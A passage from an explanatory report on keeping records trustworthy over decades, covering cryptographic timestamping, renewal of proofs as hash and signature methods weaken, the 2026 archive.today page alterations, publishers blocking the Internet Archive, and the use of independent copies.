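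The 1991 paper also proposed a scheme without a central service. The file's hash determines which *k* members of a large group must sign and date it, so the customer cannot choose accomplices as witnesses. If a share *ε* of the members would lie, a forger has to try about *ε*⁻ᵏ hashes before finding one that selects only dishonest members. With half the members dishonest and 80 witnesses, that is about 10²⁴ attempts. If 90 per cent were dishonest, the same protection would require about 526 witnesses, and collecting that many signatures would be inconvenient.

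### A Merkle tree for four records

A newspaper advertisement for each record would be far too expensive. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) therefore proposed combining many records' hashes into one with a Merkle tree, which the cryptographer Ralph Merkle had devised for another purpose. A Merkle tree combines hashes in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, until only one hash, the root, remains.

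The library can build a small one by hand for the 2021 poll. Suppose hashes have only two digits, and the survey file's hash is 27, the questionnaire's 64, the codebook's 82 and the interviewer instructions' 35. The library combines two hashes by multiplying the left one by 3 and the right one by 7, adding the results and keeping the last two digits.

| Hashes combined | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
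| Survey file and questionnaire | 3 × 27 + 7 × 64 = 529 | 29 |
| Codebook and interviewer instructions | 3 × 82 + 7 × 35 = 491 | 91 |
| The two results above | 3 × 29 + 7 × 91 = 724 | 24 |

The library prints the root, 24, in a newspaper. To prove later that the codebook was one of the four records, it shows the codebook and two hashes, 35 and 29, and says which side each goes on. A sceptic calculates the codebook's hash, 82, combines it with 35 to get 91, and combines 29 with 91 to get 24, which matches the printed root. The sceptic doesn't need to see the other three records.

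If someone had altered the codebook so that its hash became 83, the same steps would give 94 and then 45, which would not match the newspaper. Two-digit hashes are too short for practical use, because about one altered codebook in a hundred would still have the hash 82. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces 32-byte hashes, which have about 10⁷⁷ possible values.

Doubling the number of records adds only one hash to a proof. A tree with 1,048,576 (2²⁰) records has 20 levels of pairs, so the proof for one record needs 20 hashes. At 32 bytes each, they take up 640 bytes, about as much as a short paragraph of text. In a simple chain with one published hash for every million records, a sceptic might have to follow a million links to check one record.

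The library could put its 150 interviews from 2027 into their own tree and publish one root for all of them. Each interview would then need a proof of at most eight hashes. If a respondent withdrew, the library would delete the interview and keep only its hash.

### Choosing a timestamping service

The main services differ in whom their users have to trust and in how anyone would notice cheating.

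| Method | Whom to trust | How cheating would show |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamping authority under RFC 3161 | The authority's honesty, clock and secret key | Perhaps in an audit, but not in the timestamp itself |
| OpenTimestamps | The computers that maintain Bitcoin's ledger, as a group | The proof would not lead to the ledger's copy of the root |
| Public append-only log | The people who watch the log, more than its operator | Two signed roots would contradict each other |
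| Hash printed in a newspaper | Libraries that keep the newspaper | The printed copies would differ from the claimed root |

RFC 3161, an internet standard from 2001, sets out how an authority can timestamp a record. The library sends the authority a hash of the record, and the authority adds the time and a serial number, signs the result and returns it within seconds. Many programs support this method. In the European Union, courts presume that the time on a timestamp from an officially approved provider is accurate. But if an authority backdates a timestamp, or a thief copies its key and forges one, the false timestamp looks exactly like a genuine one.

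OpenTimestamps relies on Bitcoin, a digital currency whose ledger is stored on thousands of computers. Its servers collect hashes from many users, build a Merkle tree and put the root in a Bitcoin transaction. The user then receives the path from the file to the ledger. Adding a block of transactions to the ledger takes an enormous amount of calculation, and a forger changing an old block would have to redo that work for it and every block since. The recorded times can be wrong by an hour or two, which hardly matters for a survey. Until the root reaches the ledger, usually within hours, the user has to trust the server.

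An append-only log is a public list that its operator may extend but not rewrite. Browser makers already require most websites' certificates to appear in such logs. The operator regularly signs the root of a Merkle tree of all the entries. If the operator added two records with a combined hash of 50 to the small tree above, the new root would be the last two digits of 3 × 24 + 7 × 50 = 422, which are 22. Anyone who had saved the old root, 24, could use the 50 to check that the new tree still contained the first four records unchanged.

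A dishonest operator could show one version of the log to the library and another to everyone else. The operator would then have signed two different roots, which together would prove the fraud. But somebody has to compare them, so a log that nobody watches gives little more protection than a single authority.

The library can timestamp the same root with several methods at almost no extra cost. An RFC 3161 timestamp would be the easiest to use in court, and OpenTimestamps would provide evidence that does not depend on the timestamping authority's key.

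### Finding the earliest date

A timestamp gives the latest date on which a file could have been created. A file stamped on 1 March 2027 could have been created a day earlier or ten years earlier. Haber and Stornetta therefore advised people to treat a timestamp only as evidence that a document has not been backdated.

To prove that a record was completed after a certain time, the library can include something in it that nobody could have known before then. The hash of a new Bitcoin block would work, as would the closing prices of several hundred shares. Suppose the library collects chatbots' answers about nuclear power on 1 March, adds the hash of a block created at nine that morning to the file, and gets the file timestamped at six in the evening. Somebody must have assembled the file between those two times, because it contains a number that did not exist before nine.

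The answers inside could still be older, since a careless employee might have pasted in February's answers and the block's hash would not reveal this. Haber and Stornetta noted that timestamping can limit both how early and how late a record could have been made if it is part of creating the record. Their example was a telephone exchange that could not connect a call without information from the previous one. The library could similarly have interview respondents copy the day's number onto the paper questionnaire by hand. This would make it harder to prepare a questionnaire in advance, although a forger who left a space could add the number later.

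### Dating changes to web pages

Dated copies can also show when a web page changed. If a sentence in an archive's copy from 3 May is worded differently in its copy from 7 May, the change happened between those dates. The page may also have changed and changed back between the archive's visits, and the copies would not show this.

Artificial Wasteland's *When the Wall Went Up* used this method to find out when websites began refusing the project's automated reader. A site's robots.txt file lists which pages such programs may visit, and the Internet Archive saves old copies of it. On 12 September 2026, 90 of the sites refused access. For 55 of them, the archive held a copy that allowed the program and a later one that refused it. The median gap between the two copies was 4.1 days, and 46 of the gaps were shorter than 30 days, but the longest was 1,388 days.

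Another 19 sites were already refusing access in the first copy examined, so the method gives only the latest date by which they could have started. Thirteen refused in September but not in any archived copy, and three had no usable copies. The project notes that the width of a gap depends on how often the archive visited, not on how quickly the web changes. A researcher who wants to know whether an encyclopedia article changed before or after a chatbot's release therefore has to check how often the archive saved that article.

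These dates also depend on the archive's own records of its visits. The library can rely less on those records by saving important pages itself and timestamping each copy the same day.

### What a timestamp leaves open

A timestamp does not show that a report is true, because a false one is just as easy to timestamp. It also does not show that a person wrote the text, but a date from before capable language models existed is strong evidence that one did, as in the Dendro dataset.

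Timestamps can also give a misleading impression of foresight. Suppose a forecaster faces ten yes-or-no questions about 2027, such as whether support for nuclear power will pass 50 per cent. There are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible sets of answers. The forecaster writes them all down, puts them in one Merkle tree and pays for one timestamp. A year later the forecaster reveals the set that turned out to be right, with a genuine proof of ten hashes, and never mentions the other 1,023.

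A polling firm could play the same trick with several versions of its results. The usual defence is to number all the forecasts or results and announce in advance where they will appear. If the firm promises to list every final data file in a public log under its own name, readers will be able to see a second version there. Readers should be wary of a timestamped prediction that nobody had heard of before it came true.

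Timestamps can also help reveal missing records. Haber and Stornetta suggested that a company hash every document it creates in a day, list the hashes in a log and timestamp the log. An auditor could then tell if someone had destroyed a listed document, but would learn nothing about documents that nobody listed. Linking the entries in a chain also fixes their order, which Bayer and colleagues thought important for laboratory notebooks.

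Routine timestamping also protects documents whose importance becomes clear only long after they are created. Haber and Stornetta noted that nobody has a reason to falsify such documents until then. Much of what an archive would keep to measure AI's influence seems to be of this kind. A polling firm in 2021 could hardly have known which of its survey answers would embarrass a chatbot company in 2031. If it timestamped all the answers as it collected them, nobody who later had a motive to change one could do so undetected.

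A timestamp cannot prove that a record existed before it was stamped. If a newspaper finds a file that it believes dates from 2019 and first timestamps it in December 2026, the timestamp proves only that the file existed by December 2026. The file's displayed creation date adds very little, since anyone can change it. The case for 2019 has to come from independent evidence from that year, such as a copy received by a library, a web archive's capture or a printed article that quotes the file in detail.

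The library is in this position with the 2021 survey, which it buys in 2027. It should still timestamp the file on the day it arrives, because that rules out any forgery made after 2027, including one made with the AI tools available by 2031.

### How proofs age

Certificates usually expire after a few years, and their issuers sometimes revoke them. If the library timestamps a signed file while the signature is still good, it can show later that the signature predates the certificate's expiry or revocation, or a leak of the key. Bayer and colleagues explain that the timestamp must cover the file and its signature together, because anyone can produce new signatures with a leaked key. The library also needs to keep the certificate and evidence that it was valid at the time.

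Researchers usually begin to break a hash function by finding collisions, which are pairs of different files with the same hash. The 1992 paper cited MD4 as a function that seemed reasonably secure, but a cryptographer found collisions in it within a few years. Researchers found collisions in its successor, MD5, in 2004, and in 2017 they produced two different PDF files with the same hash under SHA-1, another common function.

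A dishonest author can use a collision to prepare two versions of a file in advance. The author might create two survey reports with the same hash, one giving support for nuclear power as 40 per cent and the other as 55, then timestamp the hash and later reveal whichever report is more useful. It is much harder to find a different file that has the same hash as an existing, honest one. An MD5 hash that a polling firm published in 2003 is therefore still fairly good evidence that outsiders have not altered the file, but weaker evidence that the firm itself has not substituted another version.

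Haber and Stornetta hoped that strict formats would help, because a random string of characters rarely makes a readable document. Modern file formats weaken this protection because they can hold data that readers never see.

Quantum computers threaten signatures much more than hashes. RSA, one of the most common signature methods, relies on the difficulty of factoring a large number into the two primes that produce it. A large enough quantum computer could do this quickly. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, estimates that a machine with fewer than a million error-prone quantum bits could factor a 2048-bit number in under a week. In an estimate he co-published in 2019, the machine needed 20 million quantum bits but only eight hours. Physics World's *New findings shorten the road to cryptographically relevant quantum computers* reports that later results may bring the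 danger closer still, but that today's machines are too small and error-prone.

If a sufficiently powerful quantum computer is built, its owner could calculate a timestamping authority's secret key from the public one and sign a new file with a date from 2027. The owner could not easily change a Merkle tree whose root is already in print, because that proof contains only hashes. According to Google's *Tracking the Cost of Quantum Factoring*, signatures are at risk, but symmetric cryptography, which does not use pairs of public and secret keys, is not affected. Quantum computers would speed up attacks on hash functions somewhat, but a 32-byte hash leaves a large security margin. This is a strong reason to keep both a signed proof and one that leads to a published root for records that must last fifty years.

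Newer signature methods resist known quantum attacks better, but researchers have had less time to find their weaknesses. Anthropic says one of its researchers, working with its Mythos Preview model, found an attack that halved the effective key length of HAWK, a candidate for a new US signature standard. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic released four more papers with results from an internal version of Claude. *AI 'encryption-breaking' discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that one of them gives new quantum attacks on ML-KEM and ML-DSA, two standards already in use. These attacks would still need more operations than there are atoms in the universe, and the other three papers support the security of methods of this type.

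US agencies responded on 2 December. They saw no immediate, widespread threat, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Urge Post-Quantum Shift as AI Advances Affect Cryptography* (2026), but the National Security Agency told operators of national security systems to list the cryptography they depend on and prepare upgrades. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that the agency also wants operators to be able to replace one method with another quickly. An archive can follow the same advice by keeping a list of the hash function and signature method used in each of its proofs.

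### The attacks on 1024-bit RSA

Old signatures are already becoming easier to attack, even without quantum computers. Many records from the 1990s and 2000s carry RSA signatures made with 1024-bit keys, which use a number about 309 digits long. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced two results about such keys that its AI agents had obtained while working with cryptographers.

The first is a way to forge a signature with less computation and without finding the secret key. The method dates from 2007, and in September 2026 another team used it to forge 1024-bit signatures. Schneier (2026) put the computation at 1,380 core-years, equal to one processor core running for 1,380 years, spread over five months. He stressed that the attack worked only on signatures without padding, the standard formatting that most systems add before signing.

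Antipov (2026) reports in the Russian-language article *Четыре миллиарда запросов ради одной подделки* that two DeepMind agents repeated the computation in 3.2 days, using 391 core-years of computing time. The agents wrote about 33,500 lines of code and ran 336 experiments, without people having to debug the code by hand. Most of the saving in computing time came from better programming, not new mathematics. The team also showed that one common kind of padding gives no extra protection if the attacker controls at least 65 of the 128 bytes to be signed. It checked the mathematics of this case but did not carry out a complete forgery.

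The forger must first get the signing device to sign about four billion numbers of the forger's choosing. DeepMind used a software imitation of such a device. The attack as described does not work on a device that hashes each message itself. An ordinary customer of a timestamping authority therefore seems unable to use it, because the authority writes and hashes the statement it signs. Insiders are more worrying, because someone with temporary access to an old device could collect the four billion signed numbers, then forge a backdated signature after losing access.

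The second result would help a forger who has no access to the device. Factoring a single 1024-bit key would take between 500,000 and a million core-years, or roughly two to three years on 300,000 cores. The new method does the preparation once for many keys. This preparation takes about as much computation as breaking one key on its own, and each key then takes about a thirtieth as much. Breaking 100 keys would therefore take about 4.3 times (1 + 100/30) as much computation as breaking one. This could matter to an archive whose records carry signatures from a hundred different offices. The estimate comes from a mathematical model, and nobody has yet implemented the method.

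Nobody has publicly factored a 1024-bit RSA key, but the record is approaching that size. Ivezic (2026) reports in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* that an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor an 896-bit number in September, 16 days after the previous record. Kovacs (2026) writes in *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* that keys of 2048 bits or more remain secure.

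The US standards institute NIST no longer allows new signatures with 1024-bit keys but still permits people to check old ones. That is reasonable for now, but a valid 1024-bit signature that first turns up in 2035 may be very weak evidence that the record is genuine. Archives should timestamp their old signed records soon, each together with its signature, to show that the signatures existed before forgery became practical.

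### Renewing a proof

An archive can keep a proof valid by adding a stronger one before the old one fails. The new timestamp has to cover both the file and its old certificate. Haber and Stornetta suggested this kind of renewal in 1991 but proposed timestamping only the certificate, a mistake they corrected with Bayer a year later. If the old hash function later breaks, a forger may be able to produce a second file that fits the same certificate, and a timestamp on the certificate alone will not show which file is the original.

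RFC 4998, an internet standard from 2007, turns this into a procedure for archives. It distinguishes two situations.

| What is becoming weak | What the archive does | Does it have to read the files again? |
|---|---|---|
| The timestamp's signature or certificate | Hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp for it | No |
| The hash function | Hashes every file with a new function, adds its earlier timestamps, builds a new Merkle tree and timestamps the root | Yes |

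Suppose the library builds a tree with SHA-256 in 2027 and an authority timestamps the root. In 2033 the authority's certificate is about to expire, but SHA-256 is still secure. The library hashes the old timestamp and gets a new timestamp on that hash, preferably from an authority that uses a newer signature method. This single request renews the proof for every file in the tree.

In 2041 cryptographers start to doubt SHA-256. For each file, the library calculates a hash with a newer function. It also hashes the complete series of that file's earlier timestamps, joins the two hashes and hashes the result. These combined hashes become the bottom row of a new tree, and the library gets a timestamp for the root. This takes longer, because a computer has to read every file. At 100 megabytes a second, a collection of 50 terabytes would take nearly six days.

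A historian in 2050 checks the timestamps from newest to oldest. The 2041 timestamp is still sound, so the file and its earlier timestamps existed by 2041, when nobody could yet forge a SHA-256 proof. The 2033 timestamp must therefore be genuine, and it shows that the first timestamp existed before its certificate expired. So the file existed by 2027, the date in the first timestamp.

The series of proofs works only if the library renews each one before its method is broken. If somebody breaks SHA-256 in 2040 and the library renews in 2041, this proof shows only that the file existed in 2041. Attackers don't always announce their discoveries, so the library should renew well before a method is publicly known to be broken, and should keep a second proof that uses a different hash function.

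### Converting a file to a new format

Renewal protects an unchanged file, but converting a file changes its hash, so the old proof does not match the new file. Suppose that in 2029 the library converts the 2021 survey from a statistics program's own format into a plain text table. The library can connect the two files as follows.

1. Check the old file against its existing proof, and renew the proof if necessary.
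2. Convert the file and compare every answer with the original.
3. Write a note that gives both hashes, the program, its version and settings, the person responsible and anything lost, which also satisfies the InterPARES rules on copies.
4. Sign the note, put the hashes of both files and the note in one Merkle tree, and timestamp the root.
5. Keep the old file and all its proofs.

The new timestamp shows that both files and the note existed by 2029, but not that the conversion was accurate, because the library could have changed some answers and written a false note. Anyone can check the conversion by repeating it from the old file and comparing the results, so the library should never delete the original. If no software can open the old format by 2050, historians will have to rely on the people who did the conversion. The library can prepare for this by asking another institution to repeat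 the conversion in 2029 and sign its own note.

For data, the library can also calculate a hash that stays the same when the file is converted to another format. It writes out the survey in a fixed way, with respondents in numerical order, a set number of decimal places and the words "agree" and "disagree" in place of the codes 1 and 2. It then hashes that text instead of the file. Any format that preserves the answers will produce the same text and therefore the same hash. Because the text uses words instead of codes, the check will also fail if someone pairs the data with the wrong codebook. Dataverse, a program that many universities use to share research data, calculates a fingerprint of the values in a table in a similar way.

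The method can also work for a photograph if the conversion preserves the exact colour of every pixel. It fails if the new format discards detail to compress the picture, as JPEG does. The library then has to rely on the original file and the signed note.

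## Keeping copies that no single party can alter

If someone changes the 2021 survey file, a published hash can reveal the change, but only another copy can restore the original answers. That copy has to be out of reach of whoever changed the first one. Web archives need such copies too. During a dispute in early 2026, a popular archive altered some of its own pages.

### Altered pages at archive.today

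Archive.today saves a copy of any web page a user submits, including many articles behind paywalls. An anonymous operator has run it since 2012, and it is not connected to the Internet Archive. In August 2023 the Finnish blogger Jani Patokallio wrote about who might run it.

Gyrovague's *archive.yesterday* gives his own account of what followed. On 10 January 2026 the site's webmaster emailed to ask him to take the post down for a few months, but the message went to his spam folder. From about 11 January, the page where archive.today asks visitors to prove they are human contained a hidden script that made each visitor's browser send a request to Patokallio's blog every 300 milliseconds. This was a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack, which tries to overwhelm a site with traffic from many computers.

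On 7 February, Wikipedia editors opened a formal discussion about links to archive.today. English Wikipedia had about 695,000 of these links on some 400,000 pages, according to Tom's Hardware's *Wikipedia officially blacklists all links to Archive Today over bizarre DDOS attack*. Some editors wanted to keep the links because many sources survived nowhere else.

Evidence then emerged on 18 February that the operator had altered saved pages. As Mitchsavl recounts in *English Wikipedia deprecates archive.today after DDoS against blog, altered content*, the operator had replaced an alias of their own with Patokallio's name. In one archived blog post, this made him appear to have written comments. Two days later the editors decided to stop using archive.today and remove the links to it. An estimated 15 per cent of those links, or roughly 100,000, had no replacement.

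The operator soon reversed the edits, so a visitor the following month would have seen nothing wrong. But people had saved the altered pages at Megalodon, a separate archive that the operator did not control, and a comment on Hacker News links to copies dated 19 and 20 February. Anyone could compare those copies with the restored pages and see that the name had changed. An archive's copy from a given moment should never change, whereas such a difference on a live website could be an ordinary correction.

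One editor objected that the evidence concerned a single unusual dispute. Almost all of archive.today's pages are probably untouched, and they can still lead a researcher to better sources. But a reader who has only archive.today's copy of a page cannot tell whether it was altered.

According to its own description, which Patokallio quoted in 2023, the site stored text three times across two European data centres. This protects the text if a disk fails, but it had not helped here because the same person controlled all three copies and could change them.

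An archive's operator can also withhold pages. In June 2026 archive.today briefly sent visitors from Wikipedia to the Tehran Times website instead of the pages they wanted. An anonymous user, whom Patokallio suspects of being the operator, threatened to delete every saved page that Wikipedia linked to. On 15 June Wikipedia blocked archive.today in all its language editions.

### News sites that shut out the Internet Archive

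Wikipedia's editors recommended the Internet Archive as one replacement, according to Heise's *Hundreds of thousands of links*. Wikipedia already linked to more than 2.6 million news articles saved there, the EFF reports. Moving more links there makes Wikipedia depend even more on one organisation, which many newspapers are trying to block.

Nieman Lab, a journalism publication based at Harvard, has counted these newspapers twice. It checked each site's robots.txt file for rules against crawlers (programs that collect pages) that belong or appear to belong to the Internet Archive. It found such rules on 241 news sites in January 2026 and on 382 by May, as Deck and Tameez (2026) report in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive’s access*. Of these sites, 342 were local, and 93 per cent of the whole sample were in the United States. Many belonged to five of the country's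 seven largest local newspaper publishers. The May count seems to be the latest of its kind.

Heise's *Fighting AI training* describes the change as an increase of more than 50 per cent. Some of the increase may come from a wider search, because in May Nieman Lab added another crawler name and checked sites outside the original database.

The counts also measure publishers' intentions better than they measure lost pages. A robots.txt file is only a request, and the Internet Archive announced in 2017 that it would no longer always obey them, although it seems to be obeying the recent ones. Some publishers have also blocked crawlers that the Archive does not use. WIRED's *The Internet's Most Powerful Archiving Tool Is in Peril* (2026) reports that 23 major news sites block "ia_archiverbot", but Mark Graham of the Wayback Machine told Nieman Lab that the crawler isn't the Archive's.

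Other restrictions are more effective than robots.txt. The examples below come from Nieman Lab's January report, which Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* and Pixel Envy's *Publishers Are Restricting Internet Archive, Access Attempting to Avoid A.I. Scraping* quote at length.

| Newspaper | Restriction | Effect on the public archive |
|---|---|---|
| The New York Times | Technical barriers that stop the crawlers, as well as a robots.txt rule | The crawlers cannot save new articles |
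| The Guardian | Keeps its articles out of the Archive's data service and the Wayback Machine's page search | Home and topic pages remain |
| Financial Times | Blocks all crawlers from paywalled stories | Usually only free stories appear |
| Des Moines Register | Exclusion from the Wayback Machine | A search for its address returns a notice of exclusion |

Publishers mainly fear that if newspapers refuse AI companies their articles, the companies will take them from the Archive instead. Robert Hahn, the Guardian's head of business affairs and licensing, thought the Archive's data service would have been "an obvious place" for AI companies to do so. He considered the Wayback Machine less risky because its contents are less neatly organised. The New York Times objects that the Wayback Machine gives AI companies access to its work without permission.

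An AI company also has less reason to pay for articles it can get free from an archive. In July 2025 the newspaper owner Alden ran an editorial in more than 60 of its daily papers calling for AI companies to get permission and pay fairly. According to Techdirt, Reddit decided to block the Archive because it planned to sell licences to AI companies.

No publisher had confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company had taken its articles through the Wayback Machine, and the Guardian said it was acting as a precaution. A company could have done so without the publisher knowing, because a newspaper cannot see who downloads pages from the Internet Archive's servers. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites a 2023 Washington Post analysis that found Internet Archive data in AI training sets. This gives the publishers' fear some basis, but it doesn't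 show that anyone used the Archive to get round a newspaper's block.

Graham calls the concerns "understandable, but unfounded" in Techdirt's *Preserving The Web Is Not The Problem. Losing It Is* (2026). He says the Archive limits how fast anyone can download pages, filters requests and watches for new patterns of scraping. The EFF compares the publishers to a newspaper that forbids libraries to keep copies. It argues that the legal principles that allow search engines to copy pages also protect archives, whatever the courts decide about training AI. But even if the EFF is right, newspapers would not have to let the crawler in.

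A closed archive could satisfy both sides better. A newspaper would send each day's articles to a library that kept them from the public for, say, 20 years and published only their hashes. AI companies could not download the articles, but historians would eventually have them, with proof of their date.

Without such an arrangement, the gaps could distort measurements of AI's influence. Suppose an archive saves 1,000 pages a day, 300 from newspapers and 700 from other sites, and that language models wrote 10 per cent of the newspaper pages and 40 per cent of the rest. Machine-written pages then make up 31 per cent of each day's collection. If the newspapers block the archive, that share rises to 40 per cent, even though nobody has changed how they write. A researcher in 2031 could mistake the rise for the spread of AI. To correct for it, they would need to know when each site began blocking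 the archive.

Even where it isn't blocked, the Wayback Machine misses many pages. The Internet Archive cites a Pew Research Center finding that 38 per cent of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. The Archive's own analysis found that the Wayback Machine had saved roughly 15 per cent of the vanished pages.

### Archived pages that never existed

An archive can mislead readers even if nobody has changed its stored files. A web page usually consists of dozens of files, including text, pictures and scripts, which the archive collects separately. The archive's software reassembles them whenever a reader opens the page, and this replay can go wrong in several ways.

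| Distortion | How it happens | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Present-day material in an old page | A script in the saved page loads something from the live web | Replay the page with no connection to the live web |
| A mixture of dates | The archive combines text saved in May with a picture saved in July | Look up the date of each file |
| A file planted later | The archive missed a file in 2021, and someone who now controls its address gets a new version saved | Look for files saved long after the page |
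| A special version for crawlers | The website shows the archive's crawler something that ordinary readers do not see | Compare a copy saved through a person's browser |

Suppose a news site's page from 2021 loads its poll chart from a small company's website. The company closes, and in 2030 a campaigner buys its web address and puts a different chart there. If the archived page still fetches the chart from the live web, a reader in 2031 will see the campaigner's chart under the 2021 headline. A hash of the archived text will still match because the text has not changed.

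The ministry's library can guard against this by saving a screenshot along with the files. The screenshot shows how the parts looked together, and the files show where each part came from.

### Attacks, removals and legal deposit

Even an honest archive can be unavailable when people need it. In October 2024 the Internet Archive disclosed that hackers had accessed sensitive information about millions of its users, and a DDoS attack then took the site offline. Many of its services were still down on 17 October, when the Columbia Journalism Review published *The organization that safeguards the internet's history is under attack* (2024).

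Governments sometimes remove records they have published. From late January 2025, US agencies took down web pages and datasets, including some on health, gender and climate, after a series of executive orders by President Trump. In February a federal judge ordered health agencies to restore some of the pages. Volunteers had meanwhile organised the Data Rescue Project to copy endangered data, and Harvard Law School's Library Innovation Lab had copied the datasets in the government's data.gov catalogue. The project that saves government websites at the end of each presidential term had collected many pages before the change of administration.

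Edits to a page can be harder to notice than its removal, because the edited page may look normal. Some agencies, for example, replaced the word "gender" with "sex" in datasets that stayed online. If people had been asked about their gender, the new label misstates the question, even though the numbers are unchanged. A researcher without an older copy would have no reason to suspect a change.

A volunteer who downloaded a file in February 2025 cannot easily prove that it matches what the agency had published in December 2024. The volunteer's copy is better evidence if a stranger downloaded the file separately and their copy has the same hash.

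Legal deposit makes this kind of copying routine. Many countries require publishers to give their national library a copy of each publication, and some have extended the rule to websites. Since 2013, UK law has allowed the British Library and five other libraries to copy UK websites without asking the owners. Readers can generally see the copies only at the libraries, which makes it hard for an AI company to take them in bulk. The United States, where most of the newspapers in Nieman Lab's sample are, has no equally broad rule for websites.

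A deposit library still needs others to hold copies of its records. A cyberattack in October 2023 left the British Library's web archive unavailable for many months. A national library also depends on its government for money and legal powers, so it is a poor choice as the only keeper of records that the government might want to change.

### How LOCKSS libraries check one another

Copies in different places are more useful if their holders compare them. LOCKSS ("Lots of Copies Keep Stuff Safe"), a system developed at Stanford University, lets libraries compare their copies automatically. *Preserving Peer Replicas By Rate-Limited Sampled Voting*, by Maniatis, Rosenthal and colleagues, describes how the libraries find and repair damage through "opinion polls" among computers that hold copies of the same material.

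Suppose that many libraries hold the 2021 survey file and one of them wants to check its copy.

1. It picks six other libraries at random and sends them a new random number.
2. Each of the six adds the number to its own copy of the file, calculates the hash of both together and sends back the result.
3. The first library does the same with its copy and compares the results.
4. If at least five of the six agree with it, it keeps its copy. If at most one agrees, it gets a replacement from one of the others and checks again. With any other result, it alerts its staff.

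The random number stops a library that has lost its file from repeating the hash it sent last time. The system has no master list of correct hashes for an attacker to change. LOCKSS's *Preservation Principles* warns that giving one organisation administrative control over every copy endangers them all at once, as happened at archive.today.

An attacker might join the network with many libraries of its own. Suppose it controls 30 per cent of the libraries. They vote honestly until they fill at least five of the six places in a poll, and then they all vote for a forged file. They would fill that many places by chance in about 1 poll in 91. If the attacker could make a library hold a poll every hour, it would wait less than four days on average. With four polls a year, it would wait about 23 years. Maniatis and colleagues therefore limited how often polls can take place. They also added ways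 to detect intruders, so that even a powerful attacker working for many years would probably be noticed before doing permanent damage.

If an attack on one library succeeded, the others would still hold the original and would probably outvote the forgery in the next vote. But participating libraries run the same program, so a serious flaw in it could affect them all. Agreement among the libraries also does not show that they hold the right version, since they could all have collected a web page after its publisher quietly changed it.

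### Four copies and a shared weakness

The value of extra copies depends mostly on whether the same event can destroy them all. Suppose four institutions hold the survey file, and each has a 2 per cent chance of losing it in any year. If the losses are independent, the chance that all four lose it in the same year is 0.02⁴, or 1 in 6.25 million.

Now suppose that all four store the file with the same cloud company, which has a 0.5 per cent chance each year of failing and losing every copy. The chance of losing everything in a given year is then about 0.5 per cent, roughly 31,000 times as high as before.

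| Holders | Yearly chance of losing every copy |
|---|---|
| Four, fully independent | 1.6 in 10 million |
| Four, all with the same cloud company | About 50,000 in 10 million |
| Five, all with the same cloud company | About 50,000 in 10 million |
| Four with the same cloud company and a fifth elsewhere | About 1,000 in 10 million |

A fifth copy with the same company adds almost no protection, but one stored elsewhere cuts the risk to about a fiftieth of what it was. Nobody can measure a chance such as 0.5 per cent precisely, because the events behind it are rare. But even if the true figure were a hundred times lower, the weakness the copies share would still matter far more than their separate weaknesses.

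These yearly figures hold over a longer period only if the institutions replace lost copies. If four independent holders never checked their copies, each would have about a 45 per cent chance of losing its copy within 30 years, and the chance of losing all four would be about 4 per cent. If they checked every year and replaced any missing copies, the chance of losing all four within 30 years would be about 5 in a million.

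Alteration is harder to deal with than loss. If one copy survives a fire, the record is safe, but if two copies differ, the official may not know which is the original. A third copy can show which, if its holder is independent of the other two. A hash published in 2021 would identify the original even if only one holder still had it.

### Choosing the holders

The holders should share as few weaknesses as possible. The first priority is to choose holders in different jurisdictions, because a court or government can order every institution in its own country to delete or change a file. At least one copy should be abroad, in a country that does not routinely follow the first country's decisions.

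Copies are also safer when the institutions holding them have different sources of funding. The ministry's library and the national library have different staff and buildings, but one government budget cut could close both. A university funded by fees and an archive funded by donations are less likely to run out of money in the same year.

The holders should also use different software, storage companies and administrators. They should not synchronise their copies automatically, because if the ministry's server overwrites the other copies every night, an altered file will replace the original everywhere by morning. Each holder should keep the version it first received and store any later versions beside it.

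Finally, the holders' motives matter, and a biased holder can be useful if another has the opposite bias. Suppose a nuclear industry association and an environmental group each take a copy of the 2021 survey in 2027. If their copies still match in 2031, the official can be fairly sure that neither has changed its copy, because the two are unlikely to have agreed on the same forgery. A neutral university's copy would be somewhat less reassuring to someone who suspected the university of taking sides.

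The library might therefore choose these four.

| Holder | Country | Money | Storage | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ministry's library | Home | Ministry budget | The ministry's own servers | May want nuclear power to look popular |
| An environmental group | Home | Members' donations | Two disks in a bank vault | Opposes nuclear power |
| A university library | Abroad | Fees and research grants | A LOCKSS network | None obvious |
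| A non-profit digital archive | A third country | Foundations and donors | Its own software and servers | None obvious |

A national library would be a good additional keeper, but if it replaced the foreign university, three of the four copies would be in one country.

The version of the file with respondents' exact ages, occupations and towns needs more care, because each extra holder is another place it could leak from. The library can give the other holders an encrypted copy that they cannot read. But if the ministry has the only key and loses it, nobody can read the file. The library can instead split the key into five parts, so that any three can rebuild it but two reveal nothing, and give each part to a different person or institution.

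Each holder should sign a short agreement to check its copy every year, tell the others if the copy is damaged, and, if the law allows, announce any order to delete it. This costs little for a survey file, which may be smaller than a photograph. Copying a national web archive would cost far more, and its keepers would have to decide which parts most need a second holder.

### How long copies could last

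*AGI and Lock-in* (2023) argues that digital information could survive for millions or even billions of years. Its main subject is whether artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human, would let an institution pursue the same goals for that long. Preserving information is the first step in its argument.

A computer can correct small errors by storing each bit several times and taking the majority value. If each stored bit has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, the majority of three copies is wrong about 0.03 per cent of the time, and the majority of five about 0.001 per cent. Other error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less extra storage.

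The paper acknowledges that errors from larger events are not independent, since a meteor that hits a computer destroys every copy inside it. It proposes keeping copies in many places and replacing any that are lost, so that only a worldwide catastrophe or deliberate action could destroy them all.

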